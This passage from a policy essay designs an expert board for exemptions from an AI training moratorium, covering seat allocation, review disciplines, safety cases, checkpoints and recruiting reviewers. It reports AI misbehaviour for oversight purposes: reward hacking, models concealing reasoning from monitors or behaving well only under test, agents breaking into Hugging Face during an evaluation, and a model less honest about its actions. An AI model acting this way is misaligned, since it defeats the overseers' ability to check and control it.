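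In 2010 India's member again asked the committee to stop. The committee instead recommended a global ban with exemptions, by 24 votes to none with five abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-6)* (2010). *India holds on to Endosulfan*, from the Indian research and campaign group CSE, names four of the abstainers as China, Ghana, Nigeria and Germany. The fifth was presumably India. The German member may have abstained because he was chairing the meeting.

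Some details suggest that India's members were defending a government position. A different person held the seat in 2010, and she asked the committee to circulate her predecessor's dissent. Misra (2011) reports in *Endosulfan* that in April 2011, as countries met to decide, India's agriculture minister said many Indian states had asked him not to ban the pesticide. But there were also scientific grounds for caution. The members from Japan, Ghana and Sierra Leone had at first wanted another year to fill gaps in the data, and the committee conceded in 2009 that the evidence of harm to human health was not fully conclusive. When a government picks the expert, outsiders often cannot tell whether an objection is based on the evidence or on the government's position.

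Formal rules do not settle whether members act independently of their governments. In 2010, Colombia's member asked whether belonging to a government was itself a conflict of interest. The treaty's legal adviser replied that members were accountable to the Conference, not to their governments. Yet members also bargained as diplomats do. Those from Argentina, Cambodia and Zambia first wanted a restriction instead of a ban. After talks with the chair, they accepted a ban with exemptions but noted that their countries needed money and technical help to find alternatives.

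The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *5th Meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP5)* (2011) reports that the Conference listed endosulfan for elimination in April 2011 and that India agreed without opposition. So the committee was able to outvote a determined member, whose government eventually accepted the result. At a later meeting, however, India's member held up the review of another pesticide, dicofol, according to AgroPages' *Stockholm Convention failed to reach consensus on the listing of dicofol*, which includes a campaign network observer's claim that the objection had no scientific basis. The United States or China would be much harder to outvote on AI, since no exemption scheme can work if either leaves.

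### Two layers or a mixed board

In a two-layer design, experts recommend and states decide. The Stockholm Convention and the methyl bromide scheme both work this way. The smallpox committee also advises a political body, the World Health Assembly. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* reports that in 2024 the Assembly endorsed the committee's view that the virus should be kept for research. The same division applies to individual experiments. Miller reports in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that when the committee recommended letting American and Russian teams insert a marker gene into the virus to speed up drug testing, the teams still needed WHO's approval.

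A mixed board combines members with different mandates. One example is the committee that evaluates the effectiveness of the Stockholm Convention. States designate some of its experts and the Conference elects them, while the treaty's secretariat selects two internationally recognised specialists. Supporters of a mixed board can argue that delegates who have heard the evidence themselves are more likely to defend the result at home. The danger is that the delegates' political aims will shape the technical finding.

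The two designs work very differently when the United States and China disagree. Suppose the medical applicant is Chinese and the experts find the run safe, needed and possible to monitor, but the United States still objects. In a two-layer design, the experts' finding stands and the political body takes up the dispute. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an American veto would then stop the run. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the Council could approve the run anyway, though the United States might respond by leaving the agreement. Under either draft, the United States could not pass off a trade dispute as the experts' safety concern, and the applicant could reapply when relations improve, with most of the technical review already done.

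On a mixed board, the same dispute would begin while members were still weighing the evidence. If the American delegate could block a finding, the board might publish nothing, and outsiders would not know whether the model was dangerous. If the majority could outvote the delegate, the board could publish a finding, but the United States would not have agreed to respect it. A mixed board does better when a condition could resolve the two governments' disagreement. If the United States worries that the applicant will secretly extend the run, for example, the delegates could agree on the spot to admit American inspectors.

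Deadlock is also more dangerous when the two powers are deciding whether to stop an approved run than when they are deciding whether to grant an exemption. The prohibition stays in force if they cannot agree on an exemption, but a run that has begun to show worrying capabilities continues if they cannot agree to stop it. Giving each power a veto is therefore tolerable for exemptions but not for pausing a run, a decision both MIRI drafts sensibly leave to the technical organ.

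The two powers could also agree too readily. Washington might accept a weak Chinese application in return for Beijing's acceptance of a weak American one. A published finding would expose such a trade but not prevent it. A stricter rule would let states refuse a run that the experts have cleared, but never approve one they have not. Governments may dislike giving experts that much power, but without it two governments could agree to set aside the safety review.

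### A plan for 15 seats

The best arrangement is probably a two-layer design. State delegates would sit on the board, hear the evidence and question the applicant, but only the other members would vote on the findings. A separate council of states would then decide on the exemption. Fifteen members should be enough to cover the board's work and few enough to discuss one dossier together. The compliance committee of the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals, is the same size, according to the convention's *Membership*. The seats for the invented medical application could be divided as follows.

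| Members | Seats | Who chooses them | Vote on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts | 7 | An appointments committee, after an open call; states confirm the list | Yes |
| Independent members, including the chair | 4 | The same procedure | Yes |
| Delegates of the United States and China | 2 | Their governments | No |
| Delegates of other states | 2 | Election by the remaining states | No |

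With seven experts, two could work on each of the board's three questions (safety, need and checking), and one could stand in if somebody has to withdraw. States could nominate experts but not appoint them. Experts could keep jobs in government laboratories, since excluding people with such jobs would leave too few candidates, but they could not take instructions on a case.

The four independent members would not work for a government or a developer. In the medical case, they would press the applicant on points that specialists may take for granted, such as whether patients would notice any difference between the proposed model and a smaller one within the cap. If a finding needed two-thirds of the 11 votes, rounded up to eight, the seven experts could not clear a run without at least one independent member. The chair should be an independent member because the chair decides when to end discussion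 and begin voting. The timing of that step was one of the points in dispute over endosulfan.

The United States and China would each have a delegate because the scheme depends on both. The smallpox committee similarly includes a representative of each laboratory that holds the virus. The delegates could tell the board early which conditions their governments would accept, and could attach written reservations to its report. They would not vote, so neither could stop the board from publishing a finding.

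Delegates of other states get two seats because their populations would share the risk if an approved model proved dangerous, and because the run might take place on their territory. At least one should come from a developing country. If the applicant's state had no seat, it could send someone to answer questions.

No more than two of the 11 voting members should be nationals of the same country or work there. Even if both Americans opposed a Chinese application, the other nine members could still reach eight votes. However, the board would have to turn away some well-qualified people from the countries where most frontier developers are based.

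Voting members could serve four years, with about half the seats changing every two years. The Stockholm committee staggers its terms this way. New terms began for 17 of its 31 seats in 2010, and the other 14 seats were due to change in 2012. By contrast, all 40 terms on the UN panel end on 11 February 2029. If an exemption board's terms all ended together, governments angered by one decision could replace every voting member at once.

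## Which disciplines are needed to judge a training run

The 15-seat plan doesn't settle what its technical experts and independent members should know. One way to work that out is to go through an application and ask who could check each part. The invented medical applicant's would have at least eight parts.

| Part of the dossier | Question it raises | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining plan and forecasts | What will a model of this size be able to do? | Engineers who have trained large models |
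| Reinforcement learning plan | What behaviour will the rewards encourage? | Engineers who build training tasks, with doctors to check the scoring |
| Alignment tests | Will the model act as intended when it thinks nobody is watching? | Alignment testers and interpretability researchers |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Could it help someone make a pathogen, a poison or a cyberattack? | Virologists, chemists and specialists in computer attacks |
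| Security plan | Can the model get out, or a thief get in? | Security engineers |
| Compute account | How many FLOP will the run use, and how would anyone know? | Chip and data-centre engineers |
| Safety case | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Safety engineers from fields such as nuclear power or aviation |
| Clinical case | Which patients would lose out without the model? | Doctors, statisticians and health economists |

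*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has a shorter list for outside auditors of AI companies: AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. It would let an organisation that lacks some of this expertise subcontract or join a consortium. An exemption board also needs expertise in forecasting and clinical need. These are probably missing from the list because the auditors mainly check systems and practices that already exist.

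### What small models can predict

Pretraining is the main run, in which the model learns to predict the next token. The applicant's forecast of the result would come from pilot models. Suppose it has trained a 5-billion-parameter pilot on 250 billion tokens, which keeps the ratio of data to parameters the same as in the full run. The pilot took 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the full run is 400 times larger. Engineers bridge such gaps by fitting a curve to several pilots:

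loss ≈ L + k × C^(−a)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and C is the training compute. L is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, while k and the exponent a are estimated from the pilot runs. The removable part of the loss falls to 74 percent of the pilot's level if a is 0.05, and to 70 percent if a is 0.06. An engineer can therefore misjudge a by a fifth and still get the loss about right.

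The board wants to know what the model will be able to do, but no formula can predict its skill at designing a pathogen from its loss. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, another form of loss, alongside other tests to help judge when a model has reached a safety threshold. A board should also combine perplexity with other tests.

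The board could also narrow the gap by asking the applicant to train the lawful 33-billion-parameter model first, which would take just over three weeks on a thousand H100s at half speed. The forecast would then have to extrapolate by a factor of 3 instead of 400. The board would also learn what patients could have without an exemption.

### Rewards, alignment and dangerous abilities

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks in a software environment, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The medical applicant might use simulated patients and score the diagnoses. An RL engineer would look for ways the model could score well without doing the work, such as opening a file that contains the correct diagnosis. Developers call this reward hacking. Doctors should check the grader too, because one that rewards only correct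 diagnoses may teach the model to order every available test.

OpenAI's guidelines on RL training, published in September 2026, call for agents and people to review the training data and for graders that penalise attempts to exploit the environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, the model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else, and monitors that read the reasoning would miss it.

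Alignment testers check whether the model does what its developers intend, for instance by giving it chances to deceive them. Interpretability researchers examine its internal computations for signs of misalignment that don't show in its answers. Boards need this second check because a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track this and to set levels at which training must stop. A clean result from the 5-billion-parameter pilot would be weak evidence, since a model that small may be too incompetent to deceive anyone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators ask whether current alignment techniques will still work on more capable models, which is most of what a board has to judge about alignment before a run starts.

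Tests for biological, chemical and cyber abilities need separate specialists. Similarly, OpenAI told TNW that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). In the medical case, a virologist could tell whether an answer solves a problem that stops amateurs or only repeats a textbook. Cyber skills matter there too, because a model that can break into computers can also escape the one it runs on.

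### Containment and compute accounting

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools) reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for information on how the evaluation was scoring them. A model can thus do harm before its release, so the board has to judge the place where training happens as well as the model.

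Since then, OpenAI has cut its frontier training off from the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It runs models in sandboxes (closed software environments) and has its strongest models look for ways out. Three US agencies published similar advice on 16 October 2026. They advised developers to give agents only the access a task requires, watch any channel through which someone could copy a model's parameters, and test the shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new official term for AI.) The advice draws on established frameworks for cyber incidents, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes, so ordinary security engineers would have plenty to contribute.

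The security reviewers on a board should also work out what an agent could do before staff pause its activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's target of sending an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false before they should pause the activity, so an agent could have about an hour.

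Compute accounting involves choices about what to count. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token suits pretraining, but in RL the model also generates attempts, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If only training counts, 167 billion tokens fit under the MIRI drafts' post-training cap. If generation counts too, the figure drops to 125 billion, or to about 71 billion if the model makes four attempts for each one it learns from. The board has to choose a rule in advance and check the declared total against how fast and how long the chips ran. If they ran at half speed, as declared, but for fourteen weeks instead of ten, somebody has to explain 40 percent more computation.

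### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case brings this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to development, including training, as well as to deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual route to government approval. Developers would first notify the government of a frontier run, later submit a risk assessment or safety case, and eventually perhaps need permission, as they would for a rocket launch or a high-risk biological experiment. The regulator would not let a run start unless it was satisfied that the risk was low enough.

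OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. Its guidelines do not cover pretraining, the stage where the medical applicant exceeds the main cap, so a board could not adopt them unchanged.

The medical applicant might claim in its safety case that training the model will not cause serious harm outside the laboratory. It might argue that tests during the run would reveal a dangerous ability, that monitors would catch the model using it, and that the sandbox would contain the model if both failed. If each safeguard fails in one dangerous situation out of ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one out of a thousand.

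A safety engineer from a nuclear plant would first question whether the safeguards are independent. A model that knows when people are watching could pass the tests, behave well in front of the monitors and wait for a gap in the sandbox. If that happens in one dangerous situation out of twenty, the combined failure rate is at least 5 percent, or fifty times the applicant's figure. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation routinely look for such problems, which they call common-cause failures. But for AI they would lack the operating history that lets them estimate failure rates in their own industries. OpenAI concedes that AI safety cases will struggle to be as rigorous as the ones in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

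At OpenAI, a member of another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情). Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. An exemption board should copy the written dissent, but because all these people work for OpenAI, one of the board's own members should write it, preferably someone from a different discipline than the main reviewer.

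The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but worries about their "enumeration pattern", presumably because a list of risks covers only those somebody thought of. He doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. This objection is stronger for frontier models than for the medical model, which is close in size to models people have already studied, though its biological data would still be unusual.

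### Judging a model that does not exist yet

Testers can prompt a trained model, attack it and examine its internals. Before training, the board has evidence only about pilot runs, earlier models and plans. The applicant will say that these resemble the model it wants to build, and much of the board's work is to decide how closely they do.

Even a direct predecessor's results can be a poor guide to how a new model will behave. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, citing a Wall Street Journal report, the model was less honest about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to act without permission. Anyone who had used GPT-6 Astra's results to predict the new model's behavior would have been too optimistic. OpenAI hopes to do further RL on the same base model, which suggests that it blames the later training more than the pretraining.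 A board should therefore review the RL stage separately, even if it has already approved the pretraining.

Tests on a finished model also have gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks found failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company could pause access and write new tests, but a board deciding before training has no such trial period.

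It can let a run proceed in steps instead. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested at smaller scale, as it announced in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Testing during training is also an established idea in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, and include conditions for halting development. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and has sent staff to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.)

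For the medical run, the board could order a halt at three checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model). The run would reach them after one week, a little over three weeks and nearly seven weeks if the chips worked at half speed.

| Checkpoint | Share of the run | What the board checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10% | Whether loss and medical skill match the forecast |
| 10^24 FLOP | 33% | The same, plus biological, chemical and cyber tests |
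| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 67% | All of these again, plus alignment tests |

Reviewers would have to give each copy brief further training before testing it, because an unfinished model often can't follow instructions well enough for a test to measure its knowledge. Otherwise it might fail a biology test only because it couldn't follow the question.

The stopping rules should be set before the run starts, because by the third checkpoint the applicant will have used two-thirds of its compute and will have a strong reason to argue for finishing. One rule could end the run if a checkpoint's score on laboratory troubleshooting exceeds a limit the board's virologists have chosen. Another could end it if any ability, even a harmless one, departs from the forecast by more than a stated margin, because the board relied on that forecast when it approved the run. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that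 audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

Checks made at checkpoints do not cover the training between them. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training than after release, because it is less sure of a model's alignment at that stage. A board should also rely more on these safeguards during training, and refuse a run with poor containment even if its forecasts are excellent.

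### Whether a smaller model would do

The board needs people who know the disease to judge whether the applicant needs a larger model. Suppose the applicant wants to screen a million people for an illness that 1 percent of them have. The lawful 33-billion-parameter model finds 90 percent of the 10,000 cases, and the applicant expects the larger model to find 92 percent, which would be 200 more patients. But if the larger model also wrongly flags 5.5 percent of healthy people instead of 5 percent, it would raise about 4,950 more false alarms.

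A specialist in the disease can say whether finding those 200 people earlier would change their treatment, and how the false alarms would harm the others. A statistician can say whether the two-point gain is larger than the error in the forecast. A health economist can ask how many patients the same money would help if spent on nurses or scanners. The AI engineers have the narrower job of judging whether the applicant could close the gap by adapting an existing model.

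These specialists should work apart from the safety reviewers until both groups have written their findings. A reviewer who has just heard about 200 missed diagnoses may judge a doubtful sandbox less strictly. Under the two-layer design, the council of states decides how much risk helping those patients justifies.

The expertise required to judge need also changes with the application. A request from a self-driving car developer would require reviewers who know about road accidents, and those reviewers would not be qualified to judge the need for a cancer model. The board can keep most of its safety and monitoring experts from case to case, but it will have to bring in some of the experts who judge need.

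### How broad should the panel be?

One school would keep the panel small and deeply technical, because a catastrophic mistake would most likely be technical and a member who cannot follow a training plan has to trust one who can. Adding members who cannot follow the plan gives the panel more votes but does not necessarily improve its judgement, and it exposes the applicant's secrets to more people. OpenAI's own reviewers of safety cases are a technical group of this kind, which includes the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

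People who study how AI affects its users argue for including a wide range of disciplines. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) call for evaluation teams that combine technical testing with interviewing, risk analysis and knowledge of the setting, and in some cases include members of the affected community. They cite a testing framework in which disabled people and disability advocates join the teams that look for a system's faults. They also worry that evaluators and developers' staff have too similar an outlook. The auditors Brundage and colleagues describe are more technical, but the risks to cover still include self-harm and addiction to AI, which few engineers know much about.

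Most of these arguments concern AI systems in use, while an exemption board rules on the training run that comes first. A patients' group can add little on whether a sandbox will contain the system, but it can advise on whether patients want the proposed screening and on the use of their records as training data. A lawyer can tell the board whether a condition would survive the applicant's bankruptcy, when creditors might try to sell the model's parameters. Broad membership therefore helps most in judging need and setting the conditions of an approval, and least in judging the safety of the run.

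There is little evidence on how a panel's mix of disciplines affects its judgement. Kalkar and colleagues report a survey in which participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification, but the survey measured what people trust, not which panels judge correctly. Reactions to the Hugging Face break-in are more informative. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, AI safety researchers saw mainly a failure of alignment, while cybersecurity practitioners saw a company that had skipped basic precautions. A panel of safety researchers would probably have told OpenAI to change how it trains its models, and a panel of cybersecurity practitioners would probably have told it to fix its network. The essay finds merit in both readings, arguing that known controls would have prevented the incident but will not be enough for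 more capable agents.

That suggests a panel's mix of disciplines affects which remedies it considers. It is unknown whether mixed panels reach more accurate verdicts, since nobody seems to have given the same training dossier to differently composed panels and compared the results. Experience under the ozone treaty doesn't settle this either, because the 2004 reforms that broadened the methyl bromide committee's expertise also changed its rules on evidence and reasons.

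On this evidence, specialists should have the most say in the safety finding, but they should come from technical fields whose experts tend to disagree, above all alignment and security. The independent members can include people who represent law and patients' interests, and the board can hear other groups as witnesses.

### Covering every field twice

The 15-seat plan suggested two experts for each of the board's questions. That is too few for safety, which alone involves seven fields. The medical application needs ten fields in all, and each should have two people so that one recusal does not leave a field without an expert, for a total of 20 places. If each of the 11 voting members covers two fields, the board has 22 places, which leaves one for law and one for patients' interests.

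In the matrix below, A to G are the technical experts and H to K are the independent members. H chairs the board. The board could not approve the medical run without an answer in every cell with two letters.

| Field | Is it safe? | Is it needed? | Can anyone check the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and forecasting | A, B | A, B | |
| RL environments | B, C | | |
| Alignment and interpretability | C, K | | |
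| Biological and chemical risk | D, K | | |
| Cyber capabilities | E, G | | |
| Security and containment | E, F | | E, F |
| Compute accounting | | | A, F |
| Safety-case review | G, H | | G, H |
| Medicine | | D, J | |
| Statistics and health economics | | I, J | |
| Law | | | H |
| Patients' interests | | I | |

Some of these people would be hard to find. D is a doctor who has worked with dangerous viruses, G is a nuclear safety engineer who has tested control systems against hackers, and K evaluates models for both deception and biological knowledge. A member's second field should be one they have worked in, because someone who has only read about RL is unlikely to spot a bad grader. Even so, many fields would have one leading specialist and one colleague who can follow the argument but might not have found the flaw alone. Charnock and colleagues recommend drawing evaluators from several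 organisations where necessary, and the board could similarly hire outside teams for the detailed testing.

The board would still cover every critical cell in the matrix if any one member were recused, but ten of the 55 possible pairs of members would leave a critical cell empty if both withdrew. If recusals were random, a double recusal would have an 18 percent chance of leaving such a gap. They won't be random, because A, B and C all come from the small group of people who train large models and are the most likely to have worked for the same developer. If A and B both had to withdraw from the medical case, nobody left on the board could check the forecast on which the rest of the safety case depends. The board should keep at least two outside forecasters on call, and return the verdict "unable to assess" if neither is available.

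## Finding enough qualified reviewers outside the developers

The matrix doesn't show how many days the 11 voting members could spare or whether the board could recruit them. Some fields have very few specialists, and many of those work or have worked for the companies that would apply for exemptions.

### How much work 24 requests would make

Suppose the board receives 24 requests a year and spends 90 reviewer-days on each. Both numbers are invented, since no board has a record to draw on. The work would total 2,160 reviewer-days a year, which would require 54 members if they kept their other jobs and gave 40 days each, or about 11 if they worked full time and spent 200 days each on reviews.

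The 15-seat plan has eleven voting members, who could do all the reviewing themselves only if every one of them worked full time. Even then, they would have just 40 days left between them, less than half the time needed for one more dossier. With 54 part-time reviewers, the board would have to pick a team for each case, and most voting members would rule on evidence they had not examined.

Ninety days of work is a tight allowance for the medical application, which covers ten fields. That leaves nine days per field, or four and a half for each of the two people responsible for it. Some outside evaluators now get much longer. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will send six people for four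 months to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. At 200 working days a year, that is about 400 days of work, mostly on alignment, which is a single field in the matrix.

Apollo will run its own tests on several models, so a board reviewing one medical run might need less time. But if each of the 24 requests took 400 days of work, they would occupy 48 full-time reviewers or 240 part-time ones.

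The calculation also holds only if any reviewer can do any of the work. At nine days per request, forecasting alone would take 216 days a year, slightly more than one full-time specialist can work, and a doctor with a free month could not do it instead. Requests may arrive in bunches, and six in the same month would keep 11 full-time reviewers busy for about three months.

### Headcounts and pay in 2026

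The largest known team outside the developers is the British government's AI Security Institute, whose website gives an undated count of more than 100 technical staff. In *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job advert with a deadline of 19 July 2026, the institute calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team dedicated to understanding the risks of advanced AI. There seem to be no comparable current counts for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the EU AI Office, so any total for the public sector would be a guess.

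The independent evaluators are much smaller. METR had about 35 employees in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, up from 20 in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Its staff has grown by about 25 percent a year, while demand has grown much faster. In October 2026, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* described Anthropic and OpenAI turning to a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, that had attracted little attention two months earlier.

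These groups have few staff to divide among developers. METR, for example, had committed six researchers, about a sixth of its staff, to Anthropic by mid-October, and a month later it also signed up with OpenAI. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

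Some published totals are misleading. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which it valued at about £1 billion for 2024. It adds that independent third parties are a relatively small part of that market, and few of them are likely to have examined a frontier training run. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (October 2026) repeats a film's claim that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety, against more than 20,000 who work on artificial general intelligence. The AI Security Institute and METR alone would account for about two-thirds of those 200, without counting any safety researchers at developers or universities, so either the film used a very narrow definition or its figure is too low.

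METR also provides the clearest evidence on pay. In September 2026 its job adverts offered up to $503,000 a year, yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers. She blamed a lack of talent, not of money, and METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million. At that salary, the nonprofit is presumably competing with the developers, which can offer shares as well. Few civil-service pay scales come close to METR's. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* quotes the expert Wallich, who counts pay among the overlooked problems of public bodies. He adds that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff, and that slow security clearance can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions.

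All these figures come from a market with no cap on training. A moratorium would stop most of the work that pretraining engineers do, so many more of them might be willing to join a board, and for less money. Their recent experience would be harder to replace a few years later, when hardly anyone would have trained a large model recently. They might also hope to return to their old jobs, which the conflict-of-interest rules would need to address.

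### Do the reviewers think like the developers?

Many people who lead outside evaluation learned the work at a developer. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she founded METR in 2022. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026), a New York Times report, describes the institute as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google.

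Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies hire. They quote three researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, who wrote in September 2026 of "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often share friends and professional networks, and have similar ideas about what makes AI dangerous. The researchers fear an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny.

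This would undermine the plan to cover every field twice. A second alignment expert is there to notice what the first missed, but two people who learned the same methods from the same colleagues may well miss the same thing. The board would then overestimate how independent their opinions were. Friendship may also make a reviewer hesitate to call a former colleague's safety case careless.

The evidence for the overlap is mostly qualitative. Kalkar and colleagues cite *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), which draws on interviews with 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, the business of checking claims about AI systems. Nobody seems to have counted how many evaluators once worked for developers, or compared their verdicts with those of other evaluators.

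Defenders of former insiders reply that experience at a developer is what makes a reviewer competent. Developers publish little about how they train their largest models, so someone who has never trained one may not know which parts of a plan usually go wrong. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune argues that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Former employees can also be critical of their old employer. Barnes, who described herself to TIME as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, left partly because she thought she could argue for safety better from outside.

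This reply is convincing for only some seats. Of the 11 voting members in the matrix, A, B and C need experience training large models, and E and F may need to know how a developer's systems are set up. The virologist, the nuclear engineer and the statistician can gain their expertise outside the developers, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that such specialised knowledge is one of the main things outsiders add. Insiders' experience also doesn't make their tests reliable. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively.

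The board should accept former developer employees as reviewers in the training fields and pair each with someone who has not worked for a developer, such as an academic or an engineer who has trained large models at a public laboratory. If it can only find former employees, they should at least come from different developers. Cooling-off periods would make such pairs harder to find because they exclude the people with the most recent experience.

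### How new laws define a qualified assessor

American states have begun to regulate people who assess AI, but the definitions in their laws would not help a board much to recruit reviewers. The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' summary of three laws enacted in 2026.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it asks of them | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (July) | Auditors of large frontier developers | To be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies | Annual audits from 2028 |
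| California SB 813 (September) | Organisations that want the state to recognise them as independent verifiers | To show expertise, independence and documented methods | State designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (September) | AI auditors | To register with the state | By 2029 |

Illinois requires developers to undergo audits but names no authority to decide who is competent to conduct them. Under California's SB 813, the Government Operations Agency decides which organisations are competent, but the state does not require any developer to hire them. Registration under AB 1405 will produce a list of auditors that may help in finding candidates, but being listed doesn't show that someone can judge a training plan.

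The people Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, a command of the law and experience in managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and how to apply it. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying assessors in separate tracks. This would suit a board better than a general licence, because a single certificate could not cover both virology and data-centre engineering. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of accreditation with endorsements for specialities. Kalkar and colleagues would add regular recertification, but note that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

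Until they do, the board will have to write its own definitions, which should describe work a candidate has done. For the medical application, a forecaster could qualify by having predicted the results of at least one large training run and compared the prediction with the outcome. A containment expert could qualify by having broken out of a sandbox that its owners thought secure. Requirements like these are easier to check than "expertise" and don't depend on who the candidate has worked for.

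A board will also have to compete for staff with the auditors these laws require. From 2028, every large developer covered by the Illinois law will need auditors each year, and the federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months. According to the Fortune commentary, that bill would create a market that attracts engineers, cybersecurity researchers and auditors to independent verification. That could eventually enlarge the pool of reviewers, but in the first few years most of the new work would go to people who are already busy.

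### Where the experts live

The 15-seat plan allows at most two voting members per country, so at least nine of the 11 must come from outside the United States, where METR is based, and at least seven from outside both the United States and Britain. This excludes most staff at the best-known evaluators.

Elsewhere, experts often contribute to evaluations without being able to run them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines the three published joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and worked on the cybersecurity analysis, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. The EU AI Office, by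 contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

Adan and colleagues caution that this division of labour doesn't prove that Kenya could not have repeated the test alone. But they studied 12 evaluation projects in Africa between 2022 and 2025, and found that teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computers, funding or model access never became more than partly independent. They cite a 2024 UN estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power.

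A board could fix part of this fairly cheaply by buying a few dozen H100 chips and letting every reviewer use them remotely under its own security rules. A member in Nairobi could then run the same tests as one in London. The medical applicant's 5-billion-parameter pilot takes up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A checkpoint of the full model takes up about 200 gigabytes and needs at least three. Access to chips wouldn't give reviewers experience training large models, though, so the forecasting seats would remain the hardest to fill from outside the leading countries.

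### Which remedies would work soonest

The speeds and costs below are rough judgements, except for the salary figure, which uses the top of METR's advertised range.

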